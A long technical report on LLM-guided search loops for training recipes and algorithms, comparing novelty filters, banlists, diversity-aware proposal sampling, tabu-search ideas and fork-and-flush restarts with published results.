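where pᵢ is the probability of edit i. For 20 draws, the three favourites contribute about 2.9 and the other thirty about 5.5, so the search tries about 8 different edits and spends the other 12 trials on repeats. If a filter blocks the three favourites, each remaining edit has a probability of 1/30, and 20 trials cover about 15 different edits.

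The proposer still picks a blocked edit 70% of the time, so it has to make about 67 proposals to fill 20 trials. The extra proposals add little time if a proposal is much faster than a trial. In He and colleagues' loop, a call to the proposer took about four seconds and a training run took five minutes, so the 47 extra calls would take less time than one trial.

The number of calls grows quickly as the proposer puts more probability on blocked edits. If they hold 95% of the probability, each trial takes 20 proposals on average. A proposer that always gives its most probable answer would never get past the filter if that answer is blocked, just as the small model in Gumaan's experiment kept writing the same call when the system deleted its failed attempts. A loop therefore needs a limit on retries, and it may also have to show the proposer what the filter has rejected.

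The illustration also treats each favourite as a single edit, but "raise the learning rate" covers many possible values. Suppose the probability of 0.4 is split evenly among ten learning rates, at 0.04 each. Blocking one lowers the total for learning-rate edits only to 0.375, and the proposer moves to a close variant. In Gurkan and colleagues' study, many chains of rewrites fell into short cycles, such as alternating between two programs. A filter for exact repeats would break those cycles but let through the small changes of detail that made up most of the variety.

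### Deciding when two edits match

A filter can miss a repeat or wrongly block an untested idea. A missed repeat wastes a trial but appears in the log. When the filter wrongly blocks an idea, the loop discards it, and nobody learns what it would have scored.

With a catalogue of named edits, the code can avoid both errors by removing from the menu every edit that the loop has already tried with the current program. Chen and colleagues suggest this kind of filter for loops that must never repeat a trial, but they did not test one. Tabu search, an older optimisation method, works in a similar way.

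Free-form code has no names to compare, so *Enhancing LLM-Based Neural Network Generation* (2025) compares hashes, which are short strings computed from the code. The system removes all whitespace, computes the hash and looks it up in a database. This takes less than a millisecond and saves two to three GPU-hours for each duplicate. The hash changes completely if the model renames a variable, so the filter catches only duplicates that are identical apart from whitespace. Removing whitespace could also produce false matches in Python, where indentation determines which lines belong to a loop.

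A filter can match programs more broadly by comparing their syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code. *EvoPINN* (2026), a search for algorithms that train neural networks to solve physics equations, compares trees after replacing most names and all constants with standard symbols. Two programs that differ only in a hyperparameter then count as the same, which is deliberate because the search is meant to find new mechanisms. But the same rule would have rejected row 1, the only improvement in the short log at the start of the report, because raising the learning rate changes only a constant.

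Many systems compare embeddings of the code and reject a program if its cosine similarity to an earlier one exceeds a threshold. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) tested embedding similarity on pairs of programs whose behaviour was known. The table gives some of the results for one code-embedding model. The last column is the paper's own measure, BehaveSim, which compares what the programs do when they run.

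| Pair of programs | Same behaviour? | Embedding similarity | BehaveSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| always move to the nearest point, or to the farthest | no | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| pack items into bins, with slightly different settings | no | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| bubble sort, recursive and iterative | yes | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| merge sort, written in two ways | yes | 0.82 | 1.00 |

A threshold of 0.95 gives the wrong answer for all four pairs. No other threshold would separate them, because the pairs that behave differently have the higher similarities. The two programs in the first pair have mostly identical text because they differ only in that one uses a minimum where the other uses a maximum.

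Zhang and Lu chose their pairs to expose this weakness, and such cases may be less common in a real search. *ATLAS* (2026), a system that searches for algorithms, set its threshold after manual inspection of pairs from its own runs. Above a similarity of 0.95, most pairs were clones, equivalent rewrites, trivial edits or nearly identical parameter settings.

BehaveSim runs both programs on the same problem and records the intermediate solutions. It then aligns the two sequences, adds up the distances between matched solutions, divides the total by the length of the shorter sequence and subtracts the result from 1. Two sorting programs that swap the same items in the same order therefore score 1, even if their code looks very different. Both programs must run before they can be compared. This takes little compute for a sorting algorithm, but for a training recipe the comparison could take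 as much compute as the trial it is supposed to save.

*Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026) describes a check of behaviour that takes less compute. Its search gives each new network a fingerprint before training, based on a shared set of probes and on statistics about the architecture. The fingerprints removed 30% of all proposals as near-duplicates. Another 21% failed to compile or broke a rule of the task, which left 49%. Such a fingerprint would not help compare learning rates, because they have no effect until training starts.

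A filter can save less compute the later it runs. *From Memorization to Creativity* (2026), another architecture search, checks a network for duplication only after one full pass through the training data, so every duplicate has already used some GPU time. *ATLAS* has an additional rule that removes one program from a pair with a similarity above 0.90 only if their scores are almost equal. Comparing scores reduces the risk of a false match, but the system has to score both programs first.

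A language model can also judge whether two candidates differ in substance. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) does this for generated test tasks. An embedding search finds the three most similar tasks in the archive, and a judge model decides whether the new one is different enough. A judge could detect that swapping a minimum for a maximum reverses what a program does, but it requires another model call and can make mistakes.

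### Novelty rejection in ShinkaEvolve

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) combines embeddings with a judge. The open-source system, from Sakana AI, keeps an archive of scored programs divided into islands. A language model rewrites a program from one island, and the system computes an embedding of the part of the code that the model may change. It then compares this embedding with those of the other programs on the island. If the highest similarity exceeds 0.95, the system runs the new program only if a second model judges it meaningfully different.

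Lange and colleagues tested the filter on a packing problem, in which a program places 26 circles inside a square without overlap so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The full system reached a sum of about 2.636 after 150 programs, better than AlphaEvolve's result. In the ablation, which removes parts of the system to measure what they contribute, rejecting similar programs by embedding alone gave much better results than accepting every program, and adding the judge made little further difference.

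Lange and colleagues switched off ShinkaEvolve's novelty filter for their ten programming-contest problems. Pelleriti and colleagues later found overfitting in ShinkaEvolve's contest programs. If those runs used the same settings, the overfitting is not evidence for or against novelty filters.

Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, tested similar filters more widely. They built 12 versions of a search loop, with different prompts and different ways of choosing which programs to build on, and ran them on five tasks. They compared loops without a filter to loops with one of five filters: embedding thresholds of 0.95 and 0.8, each with and without a judge, and a filter for exact duplicates.

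The filters raised average diversity on four of the five tasks, usually by a small amount, and did not reliably improve scores. On circle packing, the average best score was 2.44 without a filter, between 2.19 and 2.34 with the four embedding filters, and 2.04 with the exact-duplicate filter. The confidence intervals overlap, so these results do not show that filters lower scores, but they also do not support the large benefit that Lange and colleagues found on the same problem.

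The two experiments use filters for different purposes. ShinkaEvolve rejects a program before running it, which saves a trial. Sakarvadia and colleagues score each program first, then use the filter to decide whether it may join the population from which later programs descend. Their experiment therefore tests the benefit of a more varied population but not of avoiding wasted trials. They suggest that a search with good early programs may do better by refining them than by exploring further.

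ShinkaEvolve's method may also work poorly on a training script of several hundred lines. A one-line edit leaves nearly all the text unchanged, so the similarity between the old and new versions would probably exceed 0.95 whatever the line does. The judge would then have to make almost every decision. Comparing short descriptions of the edits avoids this problem.

### Diversity-Aware Proposal Sampling

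He et al. use such descriptions in Diversity-Aware Proposal Sampling, their remedy for the narrowing they measured in the *autoresearch* loop. The method consists of a weighting by type of edit, a memory of accepted edits and a validation gate.

In each iteration, the proposer suggests eight candidate edits. A program assigns every candidate to one of the nine edit types and gives it a weight:

w = exp(−ln p(c) / τ)

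Here p(c) is the share of type c among the last 20 accepted edits, and τ controls the strength of the weighting. He et al. set τ to 1, which makes the weight 1/p(c). Suppose half of the last 20 accepted edits changed the optimiser and one changed the data. An optimiser candidate then has a weight of 2 and a data candidate a weight of 20. If seven of the eight candidates change the optimiser and one changes the data, the weighting raises the chance of choosing the data edit from 12.5% to 59%. If all eight change the optimiser, the weighting has no effect.

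The memory holds embedded descriptions of the last 200 accepted edits. The loop discards any candidate whose similarity to one of them exceeds 0.85. It then samples one of the remaining candidates according to the weights and runs it. If the loop accepts the edit, it adds the edit's embedded description to the memory.

Every ten iterations, the validation gate compares the in-loop gain with the gain on the audit tests. If the gap is too large, the loop returns to the last version with an acceptable gap and adds a short notice to the history. This happened about 2.7 times per 300-iteration run. The three parts together lengthened each iteration by about 1.4%.

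The table shows the effect of the parts and of some alternatives, averaged over the four tasks. The fall in clusters is measured from one-fifth of the way through the run to the end. For higher temperature and Reflexion, He and colleagues report the figures in the last two columns task by task, so those entries are averages of the published figures.

| Version of the loop | Fall in number of clusters | In-loop gain, relative to the plain loop | Audit ratio (audit gain ÷ in-loop gain) |
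|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 68% | 100% | 0.44 |
| Higher temperature | 61% | 94% | 0.46 |
| Reflexion (written reflections in the prompt) | 59% | 97% | 0.48 |
| Weighting only | 46% | 99% | 0.58 |
| Memory only | 39% | 98% | 0.61 |
| Gate only | 55% | 95% | 0.67 |
| Weighting and memory | 28% | 99% | 0.71 |
| Full method | 21% | 98% | 0.79 |

The memory reduced the narrowing more than the weighting did. He and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because the weighting acts directly on the proposer's preference for certain types of edit. The memory may have had the larger effect because it can remove a familiar theme from the choice, while the weighting only affects which of the eight candidates is chosen.

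Two older methods for keeping a model's output varied also helped, though less than the weighting and memory combined. One penalises similarity to remembered edits and reduced the number of clusters by 39%, with an audit ratio of 0.56. The other rewards coverage of different clusters and reduced the number by 34%, with a ratio of 0.59. Reflexion, which adds the model's reflections on earlier attempts to the prompt, had much less effect. This fits the earlier evidence that showing a model its history does little to change what it proposes, although Reflexion is not a banlist.

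### Choosing the threshold

He and colleagues varied the similarity threshold on the instruction-tuning task, keeping the other parts of the method in place.

| Threshold | Fall in number of clusters | In-loop gain (points) | Audit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 18% | 7.7 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 22% | 8.6 | 0.78 |
| 0.85 | 21% | 8.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 26% | 8.9 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | 55% | 8.9 | 0.51 |

The lowest threshold discarded too many useful candidates and reduced in-loop gain by about a point. Results were similar between 0.80 and 0.90, but the memory rejected almost nothing at 0.95, the value that ShinkaEvolve uses for code. A threshold that works with one embedding model and one kind of text can therefore be useless with another.

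The result at 0.95 is hard to reconcile with the ablation. At 0.95 the memory rejects almost nothing, so the loop should perform much like the version with only the weighting and the gate. That version had an average audit ratio of 0.74 and a 42% fall in clusters, compared with 0.51 and 55% at 0.95. Instruction tuning is close to the average of the four tasks in other respects, so the choice of task probably doesn't explain the difference.

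The results for memory size also contain some noise. The audit ratio was 0.68 with room for 50 edits, 0.80 with 200, 0.79 with 300 and 0.74 with 500. A run of 300 iterations can accept at most 300 edits, so memories of 300 and 500 should behave identically. The difference of 0.05 between them is more likely to be chance than a sign that a large memory blocks too much, which is how He and colleagues interpret the last figure.

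### Why a higher temperature did little

Raising the sampling temperature makes a model's less probable outputs more likely and needs no filter. He et al. raised it from 0.7 to 1.2. The number of clusters still fell by 61%, compared with 68% in the plain loop, and the entropy of the edit types ended at 1.24 nats instead of 1.18. In-loop gain and audit ratio changed slightly, within the variation between runs.

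The temperature acts on one token at a time, so much of the extra randomness can go into the wording of an edit or its exact numbers without changing the underlying idea. He and colleagues give a similar explanation: a higher temperature spreads probability within a type of edit but hardly changes the choice between types. A simple calculation that applies the temperature to whole edits predicts a much larger effect. The same change would lower the favourite's probability in the illustration from 0.4 to about 0.18, and 20 draws would cover about 13 different edits instead of 8.

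### Gains on the audit tests

Random search had high audit ratios but small in-loop gains. It drew its edits from a fixed set of 200 that the proposer wrote in the first iteration. Multiplying each method's in-loop gain by its audit ratio gives its gain on the audit tests.

| Task | Random search | Plain loop | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (nats per token) | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.108 |
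| Instruction tuning (points) | 3.3 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Reasoning (points) | 4.1 | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| Prompts (points) | 4.0 | 4.6 | 7.6 |

In the plain loop, the proposer read the results and adapted its suggestions for 300 iterations. On the audit tests, this loop gained only 2% to 23% more than random search, which picked from the proposer's initial ideas at random. The full method gained 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as the plain loop.

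The gate uses the audit tests to decide when to undo changes, which could favour the full method on those tests. But the full method's advantage is just as large on the blind tests, which no part of the loop uses. The average ratios there are 0.74 for the full method and 0.41 for the plain loop. Without the gate, the weighting and the memory together raise the average audited gain to about 1.6 times that of the plain loop, and the memory alone raises it to about 1.4 times. These results are more direct evidence for a filter in code than the circle-packing ablation because they include tests outside the loop, but they come from one research group, with three to five runs per task.

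### Filtering failures as well as successes

The memory in Diversity-Aware Proposal Sampling stores accepted edits but not failed ones. It prevents the loop from accepting a series of small variations on an edit that already succeeded, but it cannot block re-proposals in general. In the log at the start of the report, it might block a learning rate of 0.06, because the description would resemble that of the accepted change to 0.05. The failed activation function in row 2 resembles no accepted edit, so the proposer could try it repeatedly.

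Storing failures too would be a small change to the code, but He and colleagues did not test it, and the same settings might not work. In the two-day *autoresearch* run that Kahn describes, 680 of 700 experiments failed. A memory of 200 entries would hold less than a third of those failures, and a larger one could block any idea that resembles one of hundreds of failures.

*PACEvolve* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps failures in a more structured record. It separates general ideas, such as adding momentum to an optimiser, from specific hypotheses, such as a particular momentum value. A language model compares each new idea with those in a permanent pool. If the new idea matches one, the system files it under the existing idea as a refinement instead of rejecting it. Three attempts at a higher learning rate would therefore count as three hypotheses under one idea.

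The system limits the number of active ideas and the number of hypotheses under each one. When an idea reaches its hypothesis limit, a model condenses the results into a few findings. When the number of active ideas reaches its limit, the model drops the least promising ones. Dropped ideas and rejected hypotheses go into a permanent record, and the agent checks new proposals against it. A language model makes these comparisons, so the check is less strict than a filter in code, but it can catch a failed idea that is proposed again in a different form.

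*PACEvolve* reports better results than earlier systems, including ShinkaEvolve, on a task of recovering equations from data. The system also transfers results between parallel searches and returns to earlier versions when progress stalls, so the improvement cannot be credited to the record of failures alone.

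## When a failed edit deserves a second try

The main objection to banlists is that one failed trial is too little evidence to ban an idea. The trial tested one version of the idea in one state of the program, usually with a single measurement. The ban blocks later attempts even if the program has changed or the first score was bad by chance.

### Unlucky measurements

Suppose an edit has a true gain of g, and σ is the standard deviation of the measured difference between the edited program and the current best. If the errors are normally distributed, the loop rejects the edit with probability

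Φ((ε − g) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ε is the loop's allowance for noise. With no allowance and a true gain of half a standard deviation, the probability is Φ(−0.5), or about 31%. Nearly one in three such improvements could end up on the banlist. An allowance of half a standard deviation would keep out more lucky accidents, but it would also reject half of these real improvements.

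The table shows the probabilities for other gains, with no allowance for noise.

| True gain, in standard deviations | Rejected after one comparison | Rejected on the average of four comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 16% |
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 2% | under 0.01% |

Noise rarely makes a large improvement look like a failure, so the edits that are wrongly banned because of it would mostly have brought small gains. But in a well-tuned recipe, most of the remaining improvements may be small.

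The true rate of wrongful rejection may be higher, because a loop that keeps the best score it has seen tends to keep a lucky one. If the recorded score of the current best is better than its true value by one standard deviation of a single run, an edit with the same true gain as before would fail about 62% of the time. Rerunning the edit would not correct for that luck unless the loop also reran the current best.

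*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) gives examples of such close decisions. It describes AIDE², a system built at Weco AI that rewrites the code of a research agent. AIDE² grades each new version by running it on a set of research tasks, and keeps the version only if its grade beats the current best. In an eight-day run, it accepted seven of 99 rewrites, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778, an average of about 0.011 per accepted rewrite.

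Several rejected rewrites scored only slightly below the current best. One that tuned how often the agent explores fell short by 0.006, and two others by 0.004. Srikanth and colleagues describe these gaps as small relative to the variation between runs, although each grade already averages several runs of every task. Other rejections were much clearer. For example, a rewrite that used a language model to judge candidates in pairs scored 0.090 below the current best.

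A near miss is also less promising if it is the best of many attempts. AIDE² tried at least five variants of a rule for choosing between candidates with almost equal scores, and the best of them fell short by 0.007. If five variants are equally good, the highest score will average about 1.2 standard deviations above their true value. The idea behind them therefore probably falls short by more than 0.007.

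Close decisions are common in other searches too. *TabDAG* (2026) describes a system that searches for programs to create useful features from tables of data. In an average search, about 39 programs scored within one standard deviation of the program it selected. This standard deviation comes from the selected program's cross-validation scores, so it may exaggerate the uncertainty, because a difficult split lowers every program's score if they are all scored on the same splits.

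Despite these examples, retrying every rejected edit would let in many bad ones. Suppose 10 of 100 edits have a true gain of half a standard deviation and the other 90 have a true loss of the same size. One trial each would reject about three of the good edits and 62 of the bad ones, so about 95% of the bans would be correct. Retrying all 65 rejected edits would recover two good edits and accept 19 bad ones.

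The loop can accept fewer bad edits by averaging the results of both trials. If it accepts an edit whenever either trial shows a gain, 52% of the bad edits pass. If it requires the average to show a gain, 24% of the bad edits and 76% of the good ones pass.

### Failures that a small change can repair

Some edits fail because they break a rule, even though the idea behind them is useful. Agents repaired such edits in two examples from the experiments by Ning and colleagues.

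In Parameter Golf, trial 587 added a penalty called z-loss to the short training updates that the model makes during evaluation. It scored 1.072431, but the submission was 2,056 bytes over the 16-million-byte limit. Trial 596 kept the penalty and saved space in the source code. It came in 4,070 bytes under the limit and set a new best score of 1.072251. The penalty remained in the final recipe.

In the CIFAR-10 task, trial 060 finished training in 25.1650 seconds but reached an average accuracy of 95.956%, just below the required 96%. Trial 070 used the same recipe but shortened the warm-up from 10% of training to 5%. It reached 96.008% in 25.1464 seconds and became the final recipe.

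The Parameter Golf repair is the clearer of the two, because a file's size involves no random variation. Accuracy in the CIFAR-10 task rose by only 0.052 percentage points, and trial 070 passed by less than one image in the 10,000-image test set. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 0.045 points. The shorter warm-up may have helped, but chance could also explain the result.

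Abandoning every edit that broke a rule would have been especially harmful in the CIFAR-10 task, where 81 of 97 trials missed the accuracy requirement. The agents could repair their edits because the evaluator reported how far each one fell short. A banlist that recorded only "z-loss: failed" would have discarded that information and discouraged another attempt.

But an agent can keep returning to an idea that does not work, as the generalist did with the polar coefficients. A loop could allow two or three repairs of an idea before banning it and require each repair to address the reported fault.

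### Failures that depend on the rest of the program

An edit that fails a fair test can still become useful later. In the Dublin case study, three decisions about the training recipe reversed when the agent moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and to a model almost four times as large. The decisions were about mixup, which blends pairs of training images; label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain; and drop-path, which randomly skips parts of the network.

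| Setting | Effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy | Effect on CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | switching it off gained 0.68 points | switching it on gained 0.77 points |
| Label smoothing | switching it off gained 0.13 points | switching it on gained 0.30 points |
| Drop-path | removing it gained 0.46 points | removing it lost 0.60 points |

If the agent had permanently banned mixup after the first dataset, it would have missed a useful setting on the second. The dataset, the model size and parts of the evaluation changed together, so the results do not show which change mattered. The smallest effect, 0.13 points, is a difference of only 13 test images and could be noise.

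Other ideas failed again under new conditions. The agent twice tried splitting the model's attention into several parallel heads, each time at a different depth. Accuracy fell by 1.13 points the first time and 0.36 the second.

Safdar and Saadeldin propose recording the conditions under which the agent accepted each finding, such as the dataset, model size and length of training. When those conditions change, the loop would automatically retest the most important findings. They have not tested this proposal, and it covers only accepted findings. For a setting that is either on or off, though, retesting the accepted option also means retesting the rejected one. For example, checking whether mixup should stay off requires a run with it on.

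### How tabu search lets a ban lapse

*Tabu Search* (Glover, 1989) describes an optimisation method from 1986 that addresses a similar problem by combining temporary bans with a rule for overriding them. The method repeatedly makes the best available move from the current solution, even if every move makes the score worse, so it can leave a solution that no single change can improve.

Suppose a tabu search is tuning a learning rate. It has reached 0.05, and the neighbouring values 0.04 and 0.06 both score worse. The search moves to the better of the two, say 0.06. Its best next move might then be back to 0.05, and it could alternate between the two values forever. To prevent this, the search puts the return to 0.05 on a tabu list.

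In the simplest version, the list contains the reversals of the last t moves:

T = {s_h⁻¹ : h > k − t}

Here k is the number of the current step, s_h is the move made at step h, and s_h⁻¹ is the move that undoes it. Each ban lasts for t steps, its tenure. If the tenure is too short, the search can cycle through the same solutions, and if it is too long, the search has fewer good moves to choose from. Early applications worked well with lists of about seven moves.

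The method can also ban some moves for longer than others. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, a move may replace two links in the tour with two others. Glover suggests lifting the ban on restoring the shorter removed link sooner than the ban on restoring the longer one, because the shorter link is more likely to belong in a good tour.

A tabu list often records only part of a move, so one entry covers several similar moves. This saves memory, but it can forbid a move the search has never tried. An aspiration rule permits a banned move if it would lead to a good enough score. The simplest version requires the move to beat the best score so far. If every available move is banned, the search lifts the oldest bans first.

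Glover reports that in tabu search, lists that forbid repeating moves usually work worse than lists that forbid reversing them. Tabu search carries out every move it chooses, so it returns to an old solution by undoing a move. Because a keep-or-discard loop already undoes each failed edit, it returns to an old result by proposing the same edit again. Glover's finding is therefore not evidence against using banlists in these loops.

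### Applying these rules to a banlist

A banlist can use the same temporary ban and override, but it also needs to record why each edit failed. The table shows how this could work for the failed edits in the hypothetical log at the start of the report.

| Edit | What the entry records | When the proposer may try it again |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of 0.06 | scores 0.006 and 0.005 worse than at 0.05, in two runs | after a change to the optimiser, batch size or model size |
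| Different activation function | score 0.030 worse, in one run with a learning rate of 0.05 | after a large change to the architecture or learning rate |
| Model of double width | out of memory, so no score | at once, if the edit also reduces memory use |

The two runs at 0.06 differ by only 0.001, which suggests that the loss is more than noise. Two runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, but without the repeat the entry would have had none.

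Ning and colleagues' system already separates many of these cases, with different labels for crashes, oversized submissions, exceeded time limits, missed accuracy requirements and valid runs that bring no improvement. It also leaves its own bookkeeping failures out of the list of recent trials, because they are not evidence about the edit. However, their banlists also include edits whose effect was within the noise. A single such result is weak evidence against an edit, though banning the edit probably does little harm.

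It is harder to choose how long a ban should last. An entry could lapse whenever the loop accepts a new edit, because the program has then changed. In the full Parameter Golf run, the loop accepted an edit about every 25 trials. With ten roles sharing the trials, such a ban would last for only two or three of a role's own proposals. Most bans would last longer if each entry lapsed only after a change that could plausibly affect it, as in the table. But someone or something would have to judge which changes matter, and a language model might do that badly.

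An aspiration rule is harder still to carry over. A tabu search can calculate the length of a new tour before making the move, but a training loop can get the score only by running the trial that the ban is meant to avoid. The loop would need a forecast of the score, and the proposer is a doubtful source because it may predict a gain for any edit it is already inclined to propose.

*Rehearse* (2026) examined how well loops can judge an edit before training with it. The judgements became less reliable as a loop accepted more changes, so a decision to override a ban would be least reliable late in a search, when the banlist is likely to be longest. These judgements can still be useful, because the method in *Rehearse* improved the final results of three loops without extra training runs.

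Some failed edits still produce a score, so the loop does not need to predict one. Trial 587, for example, was scored even though its file was too large. If such an edit's score beats the current best, the loop could keep it off the banlist and have the proposer fix the fault.

### What researchers have tested

Experiments with language models have tested parts of this design, but they provide more evidence about preventing repeats than about recovering good ideas that failed. The wording experiment by Chen and colleagues supports recording that an edit failed with the current version. In their loops, however, retrying an edit with the same version always gave the same score, so a second try could never succeed.

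The eight-trial view in the same loops suggests that letting entries expire could waste iterations. It worked much like a banlist whose entries expire after eight trials, and two of the three models wasted more iterations with it than with the full history. It dropped failures whether or not the program had changed, so a list that dropped them only after relevant changes might waste fewer.

AIDE² added a memory for crashes to its agent without being told to. When at least 15% of a run's candidates have bugs, the final agent adds up to three recent error messages to the prompt. It does not list ideas that ran correctly but scored badly, so an idea cannot enter this memory because of an unlucky score. The final agent outperformed the original on all four outside benchmarks, but it also had a new search method and much shorter prompts. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which components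 were responsible for the improvement.

To avoid choosing a candidate with a lucky score, the final agent also penalised candidates whose scores were far from the median of the best ones. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed this rule on completed runs, it never changed the choice, because the penalty left the candidates in the same order.

None of these experiments compared a permanent banlist with one whose entries expire or allow exceptions. A loop could begin to measure how often a banned edit deserves a second try by reserving one trial in 20, or 45 in a run of 900, for a randomly chosen banned edit. It would have to rerun any apparent success alongside the current best, since about 31% of edits that are truly worse by half a standard deviation would appear to succeed.

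## Fresh contexts, separate roles and different starting directions

Banlists and filters exclude particular edits, so they can exclude a good one by mistake. A search can instead change what the proposer starts from by clearing the conversation, running several agents from the same files, returning to an earlier version of the program, or giving each agent a different direction.

### Runs that stay in one region

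In *Fork-and-Flush*, a Microsoft Research study of long searches, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on a programming contest problem. A typical run took about 80 hours, and final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0. The weaker runs stopped improving early and did not catch up when given more computing time.

Cai and colleagues mapped the programs to see whether the runs had settled on different ideas. They took up to 51 programs from each run and had a language model rewrite each one as a specification that kept the algorithm and numerical settings but dropped the coding style. The same model compared the specifications in threes, judging whether program A was closer in approach to B or to C. An algorithm then placed the programs on a flat map so that the distances matched as many of these judgements as possible.

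Each map used about 6,000 judgements, a fifth of which were held out from the algorithm. Across five tasks, the maps agreed with 85% of the held-out judgements, compared with 50% for guessing. A rule that always treats programs from the same run as closer would score 56%, so the maps capture much more than which run produced each program. However, they rely on a single model to both describe and compare the programs.

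On most of the maps, each run stayed in one region, which Cai and colleagues call an idea basin. The borders between basins are partly arbitrary, because the clustering method divides any set of points into a preset number of groups. Distances are better evidence that runs stayed in one area. On a task of packing irregular shapes into a rectangle, no run moved more than 4.4 times the typical step between consecutive programs after the first quarter of its budget. In a scheduling task, though, the regions overlapped and runs moved freely between them.

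The agent's software already replaced old parts of the conversation with summaries from time to time, but this was evidently not enough to move the runs out of their regions.

### Forking and flushing

The remedy combines two operations. Forking copies the agent's files to several parallel branches and later keeps only the best one. Flushing clears the conversation but keeps the files. The standard schedule for a total budget B is as follows.

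1. Four agents start with empty folders, and each spends about 6% of B. The search keeps the one with the best score.
2. That agent continues alone until total spending reaches 33% of B.
3. Four new agents each receive a copy of its files but none of its conversation. Each spends about 6% of B, and the best one continues alone.
4. The search repeats step 3 when spending reaches 66% of B, and the winner uses what is left.

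The three rounds discard nine branches, which together use about 54% of the budget. The line of work that survives therefore receives only 46%.

Cai and colleagues compared this method with a single uninterrupted run and with the best of four separate runs, each with a quarter of the budget. They used 13 tasks, with budgets equivalent to about $60 to $1,000 per run. The table gives the mean scores for six of the tasks and the average for all 13. For the average, they rescaled each task's scores so that the worst run scored 0 and the best scored 1.

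| Task | Single run | Best of four | Fork-and-Flush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest AHC014 | 23.7 | 20.7 | 57.5 |
| Ordering 1,000 elements at the lowest cost | 24.6 | 26.2 | 49.5 |
| Packing shapes into a rectangle | 88.6 | 90.7 | 94.4 |
| Programming contest p171 | 84.3 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Placing relay hubs | 72.59 | 72.74 | 72.81 |
| Breaking encrypted instances, out of 200 | 155.3 | 141.1 | 144.6 |
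| Rescaled average of all 13 tasks | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Fork-and-Flush had the highest mean on every task except the encryption one, where both methods that split the budget did worse than a single run. The size of the average gain depends on the rescaling, which stretches small differences. On the relay task, for example, the improvement over a single run was only 0.3%. The paper's headline 66% improvement also depends on the rescaling, because it is a ratio on a scale that sets the worst run to zero.

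On 11 of the tasks, Cai and colleagues also tested each operation alone.

| | Conversation kept | Conversation cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One branch | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Four branches | 0.57 | 0.71 |

On average, the two operations helped about equally, and using both gave roughly the sum of their separate gains. The effects varied by task. With one branch, clearing the conversation raised the mean score on six of the 11 tasks and lowered it on five. With four branches, it raised the mean on nine. On AHC014, neither operation alone made much difference, but together they more than doubled the score.

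A likely reason is that a new agent may take the program in a worse direction. A search with one branch has to continue from that agent's work, while a search with four branches can keep the one that did best. However, there were only about five runs per task and method, and the scores on AHC014 varied widely between runs.

One run on the packing task shows how this risk can lead to a better result. After using 71% of its budget, the search forked into four new agents. Three stayed within one typical step of the program they had inherited. The fourth moved 43 steps to a different region with its first submission and won the round. The run finished at 93.9, while the median single run reached 84.6. When Cai and colleagues redrew the map with another algorithm, the jump was only ten steps, but that was still more than twice the largest step in any single run.

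Three of the four agents returned to the same idea even though each started with an empty conversation, perhaps because they had all read the same program. A search can also improve without a jump. In one run on AHC014, every branch stayed near the fork, and the final score was still better than those of the single runs.

### What a cleared conversation loses

The conversation contains the agent's failed attempts and its reasons for abandoning them. Flushing the conversation removes this record, which a banlist would keep. The new agent still has the files, including any notes or old versions its predecessor saved, and it receives a short notice with the best score so far. But the method doesn't require the files to list what failed.

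The new agent may therefore waste trials on edits that its predecessor already rejected. Gumaan's very small model repeated failed edits when failures were deleted from its prompt, although a stronger agent with some randomness should repeat itself less. Cai and colleagues did not report how often their agents repeated a failed edit, but their scores suggest that any lost trials were usually worth accepting in searches with four branches.

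They also tested whether asking agents for a different approach helps. In each later round, they told two of the four agents to pick a different approach from the current one, even if the score got worse at first. These agents won 81 of 178 rounds, or 46%, compared with the 50% expected if the instruction had no effect. The difference could easily be chance. The test counted only wins, so the instruction may have made the proposals more varied without making them more successful.

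Forking is useful only if the branches end up with different scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of four branches will on average be about one standard deviation above the mean, so a small spread means a small gain. Cai and colleagues measured the spread on logic puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. It was largest when a model did about half as well as a strong conventional solver, and almost zero when the puzzles were very easy or far too hard. Forking should therefore help least on tasks that the agent has nearly solved or can't make progress on.

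### When to start again

Cai and colleagues fork on a fixed schedule because their attempts to detect a stalled search worked badly. In early trials, 15 of 25 runs used up their budget before the detector triggered a fork. Tiny improvements kept resetting the detector, even though the search was making almost no progress.

Yan and colleagues take the opposite view in their work on PACEvolve: a fixed schedule is inefficient because it ignores how the search is going. They measure progress as the share of the remaining gap that an improvement closes:

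R = (s_old − s_new) / (s_old − r)

Here s_old and s_new are the best scores before and after the step, lower scores are better, and r is the target. R is 0 if the step brings no improvement. The system then keeps a running average, called the momentum:

m_new = β m_old + (1 − β) R

where β sets how slowly the average changes. Suppose the target is 0, β is 0.9 and an edit cuts the error from 0.10 to 0.08. R is 0.2, which adds 0.02 to the momentum. After ten more steps without improvement, only about 0.007 of that remains. A tiny improvement adds almost nothing, so it can't hide a stall as it did in the Microsoft trials.

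The measure works best when the target is known, as when the task is to recover an equation exactly. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss of a training recipe. If the target r were set to 0 for Parameter Golf, the improvement from 1.0810 to 1.0722 would close only 0.8% of the gap, and the whole search would count as stalled under a threshold designed for other tasks.

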